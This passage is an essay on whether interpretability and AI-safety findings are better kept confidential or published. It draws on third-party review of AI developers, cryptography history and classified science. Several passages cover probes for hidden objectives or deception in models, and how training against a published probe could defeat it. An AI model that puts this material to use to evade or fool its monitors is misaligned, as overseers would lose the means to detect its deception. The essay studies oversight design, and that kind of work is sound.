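METR is funded by donations and a small government contract, not by AI companies, but it depends on those companies for access and uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. It was unusually frank about the effects of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships, though it stands by its conclusions.

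Until it approved the release of its information, any company could also have left that pilot without the public finding out. This makes the published results harder to interpret, because a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic could veto METR's March 2026 review, although it only had one minor point reworded. Under the arrangement it announced in October, six METR employees work with company equipment and have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. The company can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

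The words "reviewed by METR" can therefore describe very different amounts of checking. Five days after that announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review done under the older terms and based only on the company's internal report. They explained this at the top, and readers need that explanation to judge how much weight to give the result.

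### Honest reporting and sound methods

A reviewer makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but does much less to correct a method that everyone involved wrongly trusts. The earlier example of a probe for hidden objectives shows the difference. The reader initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had a hidden objective, and the probe was supposed to catch 95 per cent of such objectives with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. This version adds a reviewer who would expose a suppressed result in 80 per cent of cases. The table gives the chance that the model has a hidden objective after the developer reports a clean result.

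| Chance that the developer would suppress a bad result | No reviewer | With the reviewer | With the reviewer, but the probe catches only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

The reviewer removes most of the doubt about the developer's honesty. But if the probe is much worse than people believe, the true risk is more than three times the reader's estimate, even if the developer is honest. Outsiders are more likely to find such a fault when they can test the probe on many open models.

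The number of outside readers needed to match a confidential review team depends on how closely they read. If each member of a six-person team has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the team has a 74 per cent chance of catching it. If each public reader has only a 5 per cent chance, it takes about 26 of them to do as well. A famous paper easily attracts that many, but a technical appendix to a risk report may not. These figures assume that people notice flaws independently, which is less likely within one organisation than among strangers.

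Confidentiality also keeps the team small. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. A specialist elsewhere who might recognise an error never hears about it, and nobody can re-examine the evidence years later with a better method unless the developer allows it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

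A developer can meet part of the demand for publication without revealing its model. It can publish the method, the code and a version trained on an open-weight model, then let a reviewer run the same code on its closed model and report the result. Critics can challenge the method in public while the reviewer checks that the developer applied it properly. If the developer wants to keep the method itself secret, the public has to rely on the reviewer to judge both the method and how it was applied.

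## What cryptography shows about secret and public research

Cryptographers have long separated a method that anyone may attack from a small secret that its owner keeps. The idea dates from January 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

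The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The sender computes

c = E(k, m)

where m is the message, k is the key, E is the encryption method and c is the scrambled text. The attacker knows E and c, and perhaps many other messages with their scrambled versions, but not k. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. Cryptographers usually count a cipher as broken if somebody finds an attack that takes less work than trying them all, even if the attack is still far too slow to use.

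An army can replace a lost key in minutes, but it has to replace every machine if a secret design leaks. Enemies can also capture a machine and take it apart. A careful designer therefore assumes that the enemy has the design. If the cipher is secure on that assumption, publishing the design adds little risk and lets outsiders look for mistakes.

The principle covers what designers should assume, and they can still keep a design secret as an extra precaution. It doesn't require anyone to publish keys or private messages, and it doesn't cover what someone should do when they have just found an attack on a cipher that other people use.

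### Clipper and Skipjack

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) explains that two chips had to exchange a "Law Enforcement Access Field" before they could communicate. The field contained the key for that call, encrypted with a second key that the government held.

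Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card and found a way to keep the encryption while defeating the wiretap. The receiving chip couldn't read the locked key, so it used a 16-bit checksum to check whether the field containing the key was genuine. A random field had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep guessing until one did. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the attack in August, three months after a first draft. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met the government's basic design objective.

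Blaze found the flaw, which was in the rules for using the cipher, while the cipher was still secret. Secrecy had kept other people from reading the design and noticing how short the checksum was, but a person with a card and a workstation could still find the weakness.

The Skipjack cipher supports the case for openness less clearly. In 1993 five outside cryptographers examined it under a confidentiality agreement and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. The government declassified it on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published their first findings the next day, after several hours of work, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). They soon had an attack on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or repeated scrambling steps. The attack used about four million chosen messages.

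Within a year they had an attack on 31 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes it in full. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out which differences can never appear partway through the cipher. Any guess at the key that implies one of these impossible differences must be wrong. The attack was faster than trying every key, but nobody has publicly extended it to all 32 rounds.

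The confidential reviewers were therefore right about the full cipher. The public analysis also showed that Skipjack's margin against this technique was a single round. According to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier guessed that the NSA hadn't known the technique. But the NSA may instead have known it well and chosen 32 rounds because 31 were too few. Outsiders still can't tell which explanation is right.

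### A warning without proof

Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the random numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for addition. From a secret number s, it computes

output = x(s·Q)

next secret = x(s·P)

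where x takes a point's first coordinate. The generator also drops 16 bits from each output.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q might know a number d for which P = d·Q. Since d·(s·Q) = s·P, that person could multiply the output point by d to get the next secret, and could then predict everything the generator produced afterwards. The 16 missing bits of the output point leave only 65,536 possibilities to try.

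Outsiders found the danger little more than a year after the design became public, but they couldn't show that anybody knew d. NIST kept the generator in its standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in a widely used toolkit. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people that month to stop using the generator and withdrew it in April 2014, more than six years after the warning.

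Like Shumow and Ferguson, outsiders who study a closed AI model can often show that a method could mislead people but not that it did.

### A contest that invites attacks

NIST handled its next generation of ciphers differently, opening a public contest in 2016 for designs that would resist quantum computers. Such computers could break much of the encryption now in use. Teams publish their designs and others try to break them. In a message titled *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, NIST mathematician Liu (2025) asks readers to look for errors in specifications and proofs as well as for attacks.

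SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key, was one of the entries. It relied on a scheme from 2011 and reached the contest's fourth round on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). Twenty-five days later, an account called Doge Protocol told NIST's mailing list that it had come across a paper by Castryck and Decru, who are Belgian researchers (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on one processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the stronger versions, and less than five minutes for a practice problem that carried a $50,000 prize from Microsoft. Researchers at the security company NCC Group soon rewrote the attack in free software.

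This is the best cryptographic case for openness, because the contest exposed a useless design before it became a standard. It also shows how long open review can take to find a flaw. The scheme had been public for eleven years, and the attack used a theorem from the 1990s.

AI has started to shorten that wait. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, one of the nine digital signature schemes on NIST's third-round list. The model exploited a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, cutting the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would have required doubling the key size, removing much of HAWK's advantage over competing schemes. Its designers withdrew it,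 according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, calls this a success for the contest. That is fair, since no one was relying on HAWK yet. But the AI found the weakness with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, after human experts had missed it in two rounds of review over two years.

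### What secret groups knew first

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is much less comfortable for supporters of openness. IBM designed DES in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. IBM published how the cipher worked but didn't explain why it used the numbers in certain lookup tables, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described differential cryptanalysis, which encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how that difference spreads. It easily defeated several other ciphers, but against full DES it needed about 2^47 chosen messages. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained that his team had known the technique by 1974, had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

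A small closed group was therefore more than fifteen years ahead of the public, and everyone who used DES benefited. Of all these cases, this one is the strongest evidence for restricted sharing. But the secrecy also hurt other designers, who didn't know what to defend against. The technique broke FEAL, a cipher published in Japan in 1987, among others.

The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. The same agency had given users a hidden improvement and a weakness, and for years they couldn't tell that the tables were the improvement. The NSA's success with the tables would also be hard to copy with a network of interpretability researchers, because the NSA had thousands of staff and the law to keep its secrets, while Porby couldn't find one volunteer to run a hub.

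GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was also ahead of public research, but gained much less from its lead. In 1970 James Ellis worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same basic idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced a method very similar to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

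By then the public version was protecting payments on the web, while GCHQ had made little use of its discovery. Computers in 1973 were slow, and the agency's customers already had couriers to deliver keys. The invention was most useful to strangers with no safe way to exchange a key, and GCHQ didn't serve them. A laboratory that keeps a good method for detecting deception to itself could make the same mistake, since the developers who most need it may work elsewhere.

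### Recognising a mistake

Cryptography's results are easier to check than interpretability's, which limits the comparison between them. Anyone who doubted Castryck and Decru could choose a random key, run their program and see whether it recovered the key, without having to trust them or weigh their interpretation against the designers'. Guided backpropagation, by contrast, was mistaken for a good way to explain image models for almost four years.

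Some cryptographic results are nearly as hard to judge. Along with the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The weakened version has 7 rounds instead of 10, and the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. No one can run it because it requires 2^105 chosen messages. Anthropic reports that the model found the attack in a week and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because its program runs from start to finish.

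Most interpretability claims resemble the AES result more than the HAWK one, since an experiment can run perfectly and still be misinterpreted.

Published errors also survive in areas of cryptography where running a program can't show whether a claim is correct. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) describes asking language models to look for bugs in security proofs from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading conference. The models found problems in most of the proofs, though the results may still be true. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents found eight published constructions that failed at their stated settings or claims. One was a commitment scheme that was supposed to bind its user to a single message but could be opened to any message. The Hacker News (2026) describes a benchmark in which five AI models each broke between six and twelve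 full-strength schemes.

The harder people have looked for errors in a claim without finding any, the more readers should trust it. Suppose a published claim is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a flaw if one exists. After eleven years without a flaw being found, the chance that the claim is flawed falls to 8 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, because few people test the claim, it falls only to 44 per cent. Cryptographers earn fame by breaking other people's ciphers, but interpretability researchers get much less credit for checking each other's work, so eleven years without a known flaw would be weaker evidence that an interpretability claim is sound.

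Interpretability researchers could borrow the prize problem from cryptography. A team could train a model to pursue a secret objective, publish the weights and pay whoever identifies the objective from the model's internals. A correct answer would be easy to recognise. The contest would test methods fairly, though objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Who gains from disclosure

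The harder question for interpretability is what happens when a publication helps both sides. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, proposed a model for this in 2004, which asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The four combinations give four different policies:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Publish, as with open-source software | Share with selected people |
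| **Helps defenders little** | Publishing makes little difference to security | Keep secret, as with the positions of land mines |

Swire thought secrecy protects a minefield better than it protects a computer program, because an attacker meets each mine once, by surprise. Someone attacking a program can try thousands of times, learn from every failure and tell others. Outsiders also improve software, but they can teach an army little about where to put its mines.

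Interpretability results fall in different parts of the table. An error in a popular method belongs with open-source software, and unpublished test cases belong with the land mines. An insight that makes models both easier to inspect and cheaper to train belongs in the top right, roughly where Hobbhahn and Chan put the findings that worried them.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against assuming that lessons from computer security apply to their own work. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when people on both sides of the argument over the delay borrowed terms from the debate over publishing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers may find it by themselves anyway, and because programmers can usually write a fix within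 weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that are harder to repair than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which can't be patched. They compare this weakness to a flaw in master-key systems for buildings that Blaze, the critic of Clipper, published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

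They also reject a common defence of publication, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. That weakens one excuse for publishing a paper like the one on induction heads. But the same test applies to secrecy, because if everyone withheld such papers, the field would lose the training material and corrections that come from them.

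The argument transfers only partly to interpretability. Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. The main fear about interpretability is that developers with no malicious intent will build more capable models sooner. Shevlane and Dafoe's idea that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves still applies. For interpretability, these are probably mid-sized developers, since the largest laboratories can do the research themselves and hobbyists can't afford to train a large model.

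Work on detectors shows a deeper limit to the analogy with cryptography. In one study of a detector for machine-written news, discarding the articles it caught left ones that were harder to detect. A developer who trains a model against a published probe could produce the same effect. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a probe should still work when its design is known, with only a key kept secret. Cryptographers can follow this principle because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so even a short key puts the attacker at an enormous disadvantage. Nobody knows how to give a probe a comparable key. Withholding some details of a monitor may therefore provide real protection, even though it would be a poor way to protect a cipher.

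Cryptographers don't publish every attack immediately. In November 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax published papers and code for attacks that its AI had helped to find. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the targets were experimental schemes. On 30 November Anthropic published four AI-generated papers on the mathematics behind NIST's new standards. One describes a way for a future quantum computer to attack two of those standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The other three support the standards' security.

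Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they won't publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to other cryptography by mid-2027. Within a week, Anthropic had published one set of results and withheld another. The difference fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, because people need time to replace vulnerable cryptography but have nothing urgent to fix when nobody can carry out the attack.

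This kind of delay works because there is a replacement to install. Somebody who finds a way to fool a widely used deception probe could likewise warn the developers who rely on it, give them a few months to change it, and then publish. A finding that makes training cheaper can't be patched, so a delay only postpones its effect.

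## What classified science shows about secrecy and error

Cryptographers working in secret were sometimes years ahead of the public. But other classified programmes are a better place to look for mistakes that a closed group kept and outsiders might have caught.

### Graphite and the missing boron

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 the main candidates were graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce. That April, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson of Columbia University measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard feared a German bomb and wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed.

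In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that the German company Siemens made in quantity. They measured the diffusion length L, roughly how far slow neutrons spread through the graphite before something absorbs them, and calculated

absorption = 1 / (3·N²·s·L²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and s is how strongly each atom scatters neutrons. Their length of 36 centimetres gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns (a unit of area, where a larger area means a more likely absorption). According to the standard account in *Piles of piles* (2020), the correct length is about 50 centimetres. Because the formula squares L, that difference alone doubles the absorption.

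The main cause was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon. Bothe checked for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns of the absorption, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, and Bothe concluded that even the best graphite was unsuitable. But much of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash.

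Within months, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million in the same graphite, enough to explain the discrepancy. According to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024), the German army shared reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly.

Park and colleagues dispute the popular claim that Germany failed to build a reactor because of Bothe's mistake. In its February 1942 review, the army mentioned the boron but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, in January 1940, and Germany needed its own coke for steel. A better measurement would not have changed the government's 1942 decision to give up on a bomb, which Gottstein (2016),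 in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, attributes to the enormous industrial effort required.

The Americans came close to rejecting graphite too. Two weeks before Bothe's test, Fermi had burned some American graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but the physicist who had measured the graphite's boron content thought the loss would be small. The problem went away only after researchers found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and manufacturers changed how they processed it. Fermi's reactor started on 2 December 1942.

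Publishing Fermi's figure in 1940 would still have given the Germans a useful clue. It was 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Werner Heisenberg had predicted from theory, so they would have had reason to suspect that Bothe's much higher number came from an impure sample. Fermi's figure probably came from a faulty method, though, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

Both sides of the publication debate can use this case. Secrecy between countries helped an error persist, and the Allies were glad because the error was a rival's. But the German project was also secretive internally, which kept a correction from the person who most needed it and helped nobody in the project. For interpretability, it matters who a mistake would harm. If a developer wrongly trusts a probe for deception, its competitors have little reason to be glad, because a dangerous model could harm them too.

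Openness didn't expose every error either. Both programmes used a value of s measured at Columbia in 1935, although a higher value from Cambridge was available. According to modern simulations, the true value is about a fifth higher than the Columbia one, so both programmes overstated absorption. In 1944, Bothe adopted an average of the Columbia and Cambridge values.

### ZETA and T-3

A fusion reactor is meant to produce energy by making light nuclei collide and join in a very hot gas called a plasma. If the fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, many of the reactions release neutrons. Britain classified its fusion research in 1950. In August 1957 its new machine, ZETA, began to produce neutrons, and the researchers believed that the plasma had reached between one and five million degrees. The news leaked in September. When the laboratory announced the result in January 1958, its director,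 John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from the heat of the plasma.

Basil Rose and colleagues at the same laboratory measured the neutrons' average energy in opposite directions along the ring. Nuclei in a hot plasma move equally in all directions, so the two averages would have matched if heat had produced the neutrons. They differed, which meant that instabilities in the plasma were driving some nuclei one way and causing collisions without heating the rest. Britain withdrew the claim in May.

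Secrecy explains only a small part of this mistake. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had lectured at the same laboratory in 1956 and warned that similar machines produced misleading neutrons, but the British didn't take the warning seriously enough. An insider also found the fault, using a test the team could have run before announcing anything. Publicity probably made the error more embarrassing and more urgent to fix, but it had also encouraged the laboratory to announce too soon.

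In September 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union presented much of their previously secret fusion work at a conference in Geneva. Ten years later this openness led to a much better example of checking. At a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet researchers reported a temperature of 10 million degrees in the T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnetic fields. They also said the plasma kept its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, about ten times as long as in any other machine. Many foreign researchers didn't believe them.

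Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited British scientists to measure the plasma's temperature themselves. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how five men from Britain's Culham laboratory went to Moscow in 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They cut new windows into the machine and fired a laser through the plasma.

Hughes (1962) had set out the principle seven years earlier in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*. Electrons in the plasma scatter some of the laser's light. An electron moving towards the detector shortens the light's wavelength, and one moving away lengthens it, so the scattered light covers a range of wavelengths. The width of that range grows with the square root of the temperature, so if the range is twice as wide, the electrons are four times as hot. The brightness of the scattered light shows how many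 electrons there are.

By early August the team had used the laser on 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1.2 to 12 million degrees, and reports agreement with other methods wherever the team could compare them directly. Princeton converted its own machine into a tokamak and matched the Soviet results within six months.

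The T-3 visit is a good precedent for giving outside evaluators white-box access. The Soviet team had already presented its numbers in public but had convinced few people. The visitors took their own readings from the Soviet machine rather than reviewing Soviet calculations. Their method had been public for years, and they had tested it at home. Princeton's result then showed that the finding was not limited to one machine, much as Nanda's tests on Qwen showed that some of Anthropic's claims about Claude were not limited to Claude.

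But Artsimovich was confident and had a lot to gain from confirmation. A laboratory with a weaker result would have been less eager to let outsiders cut holes in its equipment.

### Two decades of remote viewing

From the early 1970s, the US government paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a place or object without seeing it or hearing about it. The work, much of it secret, took place first at SRI, a research institute in California, and later at SAIC, a defence contractor. In 1995 the CIA declassified its past work and commissioned an outside evaluation. The two main reviewers were Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favourably about paranormal research and had once worked at SRI, and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist.

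In a typical later experiment, a "viewer" described a hidden photograph. A judge who didn't know the answer then ranked five photographs by how well they matched the description. By chance the right photograph would have an average rank of 3. Utts (1995), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, gives the size of the effect as

effect = (3 − average rank) / √2

An average rank of 2.5, for instance, gives an effect of 0.35. Social scientists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

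Utts concluded that psychic ability was "well established", because the results were far beyond chance and other laboratories had found effects of a similar size. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed that chance was an unlikely explanation and that the SAIC experiments had avoided the obvious flaws of the early work at SRI. He couldn't name a flaw that explained the results, but he didn't accept psychic ability as the explanation, since earlier experiments had also looked flawless until somebody found the problem. He also doubted that the other laboratories had found the same thing. In one set of experiments elsewhere, video clips gave positive results and still pictures didn't, while an SAIC experiment found the reverse.

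The two reviewers agreed about one serious weakness. As Hyman understood it, Edwin May, who ran the programme, had also judged all the SAIC experiments of this kind. May's reason was that he knew the viewers' habits, such as using "bridge" for anything on water. But if some unnoticed clue reached him, it could affect every experiment in the same way, and ten positive results would be little better evidence than one. Both reviewers wanted to see the results hold up with other judges.

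Hyman blamed secrecy for part of this. More than twenty years of work had produced only ten experiments that he considered adequate, all from one laboratory, and outsiders had not been able to criticise the methods or repeat the tests. He also warned against judging the viewers' intelligence work by how accurate it seemed to the people who used it. When two psychologists, David Marks and Richard Kammann, tried to repeat SRI's early experiments, their judge matched the descriptions to the wrong places and was still astonished by how closely they fitted.

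Secrecy was not to blame for everything. By Hyman's account, in more than a century of open research on the paranormal, each generation had abandoned the evidence produced by the one before. If the government had published everything from the start, the programme might have ended sooner, but the two reviewers might well have gone on disagreeing.

The programme also had critics long before 1995. Snyder and Snyder (1979), in *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*, examined published and unpublished work for the government and suggested better methods. In 1988 a National Research Council panel found little or no support for remote viewing. Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995), in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, report that research continued anyway, with perhaps 50 to 100 more studies after 1986. They found that nobody had ever used the viewers' reports to guide an intelligence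 operation, and recommended that intelligence agencies stop using remote viewing. Closed programmes can therefore commission critical reviews and then carry on much as before. Someone reviewing an AI company's safety evidence faces the same question of whether the company would stop anything because of a bad review.

### Open discussion behind a fence

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is the best evidence that secret science can be good science. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to allow much freer discussion within the laboratory. New scientists heard lectures on the whole problem, and a regular colloquium let researchers from different groups question each other.

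This proved useful in 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned bomb. That bomb would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, and it would have blown itself apart too early. During the laboratory's first lectures in 1943, Seth Neddermeyer had suggested squeezing the plutonium with explosives instead. The laboratory reorganised around his design within weeks and tested it successfully in July 1945.

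Need-to-know rules created a serious danger at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium plant in Tennessee. Richard Feynman later recalled that the staff there were storing large amounts of uranium solution without knowing that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. They learned to store it safely only after scientists at Los Alamos insisted on explaining the danger to them.

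Free discussion at Los Alamos helped colleagues find mistakes, but it also meant that one disloyal member could give away a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with wide access there, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with the help of American research, and some wanted tighter controls on what scientists published. The National Academy of Sciences examined the evidence in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, the physicist Dale Corson.

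The panel's 19 members included academics and former senior defence officials, and all were cleared to hear secret evidence. They concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring damaging amounts of American technology, but officials showed them no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. Equipment sales and espionage mattered more. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", reasoning that the country would be safer keeping its research ahead than trying to hide it. It also argued that open review catches errors that closed groups miss.

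Even so, the panel didn't want everything published. It would have allowed restrictions on university research only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use.
- It had a direct military use, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production methods.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage soon.
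- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few cases that met all four criteria but didn't justify classification, the National Academy of Sciences suggested that researchers send their manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

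Most interpretability papers would fail at least one of the four conditions if "a less careful AI developer" replaced "the Soviet Union" and commercial uses replaced military ones. A paper on one mechanism in one small model gives nobody a significant advantage, and several companies could find the same thing themselves. A general insight that made training much cheaper might meet all four. The comparison is weaker for practical know-how, which the panel considered more dangerous than published theory. The panel thought people mostly pick up know-how by working together, but a machine learning team can put much of its know-how into code that anyone can copy in a minute.

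President Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), said that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency should classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The directive was simpler than the panel's scheme because it left out the middle category with its 60-day review, although existing legal restrictions still applied. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) cites the researcher Harold Relyea's view that the directive only imperfectly reflected the panel's advice.

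The directive covers federally funded research, so it gives no guidance to a private AI company. It also defines fundamental research partly as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under that definition, a field that routinely kept its results private could lose its claim to protection.

### Conditions inside a closed group

Nate Soares proposed a network whose members would share freely with each other, which is closer to Los Alamos than to the German uranium project. The comparison gives his idea some support, because closed groups seem to do better when people from different projects can question each other and when corrections reach the person who made the mistake. Conjecture's need-to-know rules would have made it harder for a correction like Hanle's to reach someone in Bothe's position.

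Los Alamos also had advantages that such a network would lack. It employed many of the world's best physicists full time, had a wartime government behind it, and could test its final product by seeing whether the bomb exploded. An interpretability network would more often get positive results that several explanations could fit, as the remote-viewing researchers did. It would need outside judges much more than Los Alamos did, and members whose funding or reputation didn't depend on the answer.

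These cases do not show how often secrecy produces errors, because a serious mistake makes a project more likely to become famous. Suppose that 20 of 100 secret projects leave a serious mistake uncorrected, and that half of those become well known, compared with one in twenty of the sound projects. Ten of the 14 famous projects, or 71 per cent, would then be failures, although only 20 per cent of all the projects failed. The famous cases could also understate the problem, since some secret projects may contain mistakes that nobody has ever found. Estimating the real difference would require a list of comparable open and closed projects drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, and the people who could compile one for classified work are mostly not allowed to publish it.

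## Public demonstrations and their effect on policy and understanding

A demonstration lets people who would never read an interpretability paper see one of its results, and sometimes lets them change something and watch what happens. Anthropic released the best-known one on 23 May 2024, a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge almost constantly.

### Golden Gate Claude

Two days earlier, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had described sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million possible features, though roughly 65 per cent never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. One of the working features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. It responded more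 weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

To amplify a feature, researchers replace its activation with a fixed value:

h' = h + (c − f)·d

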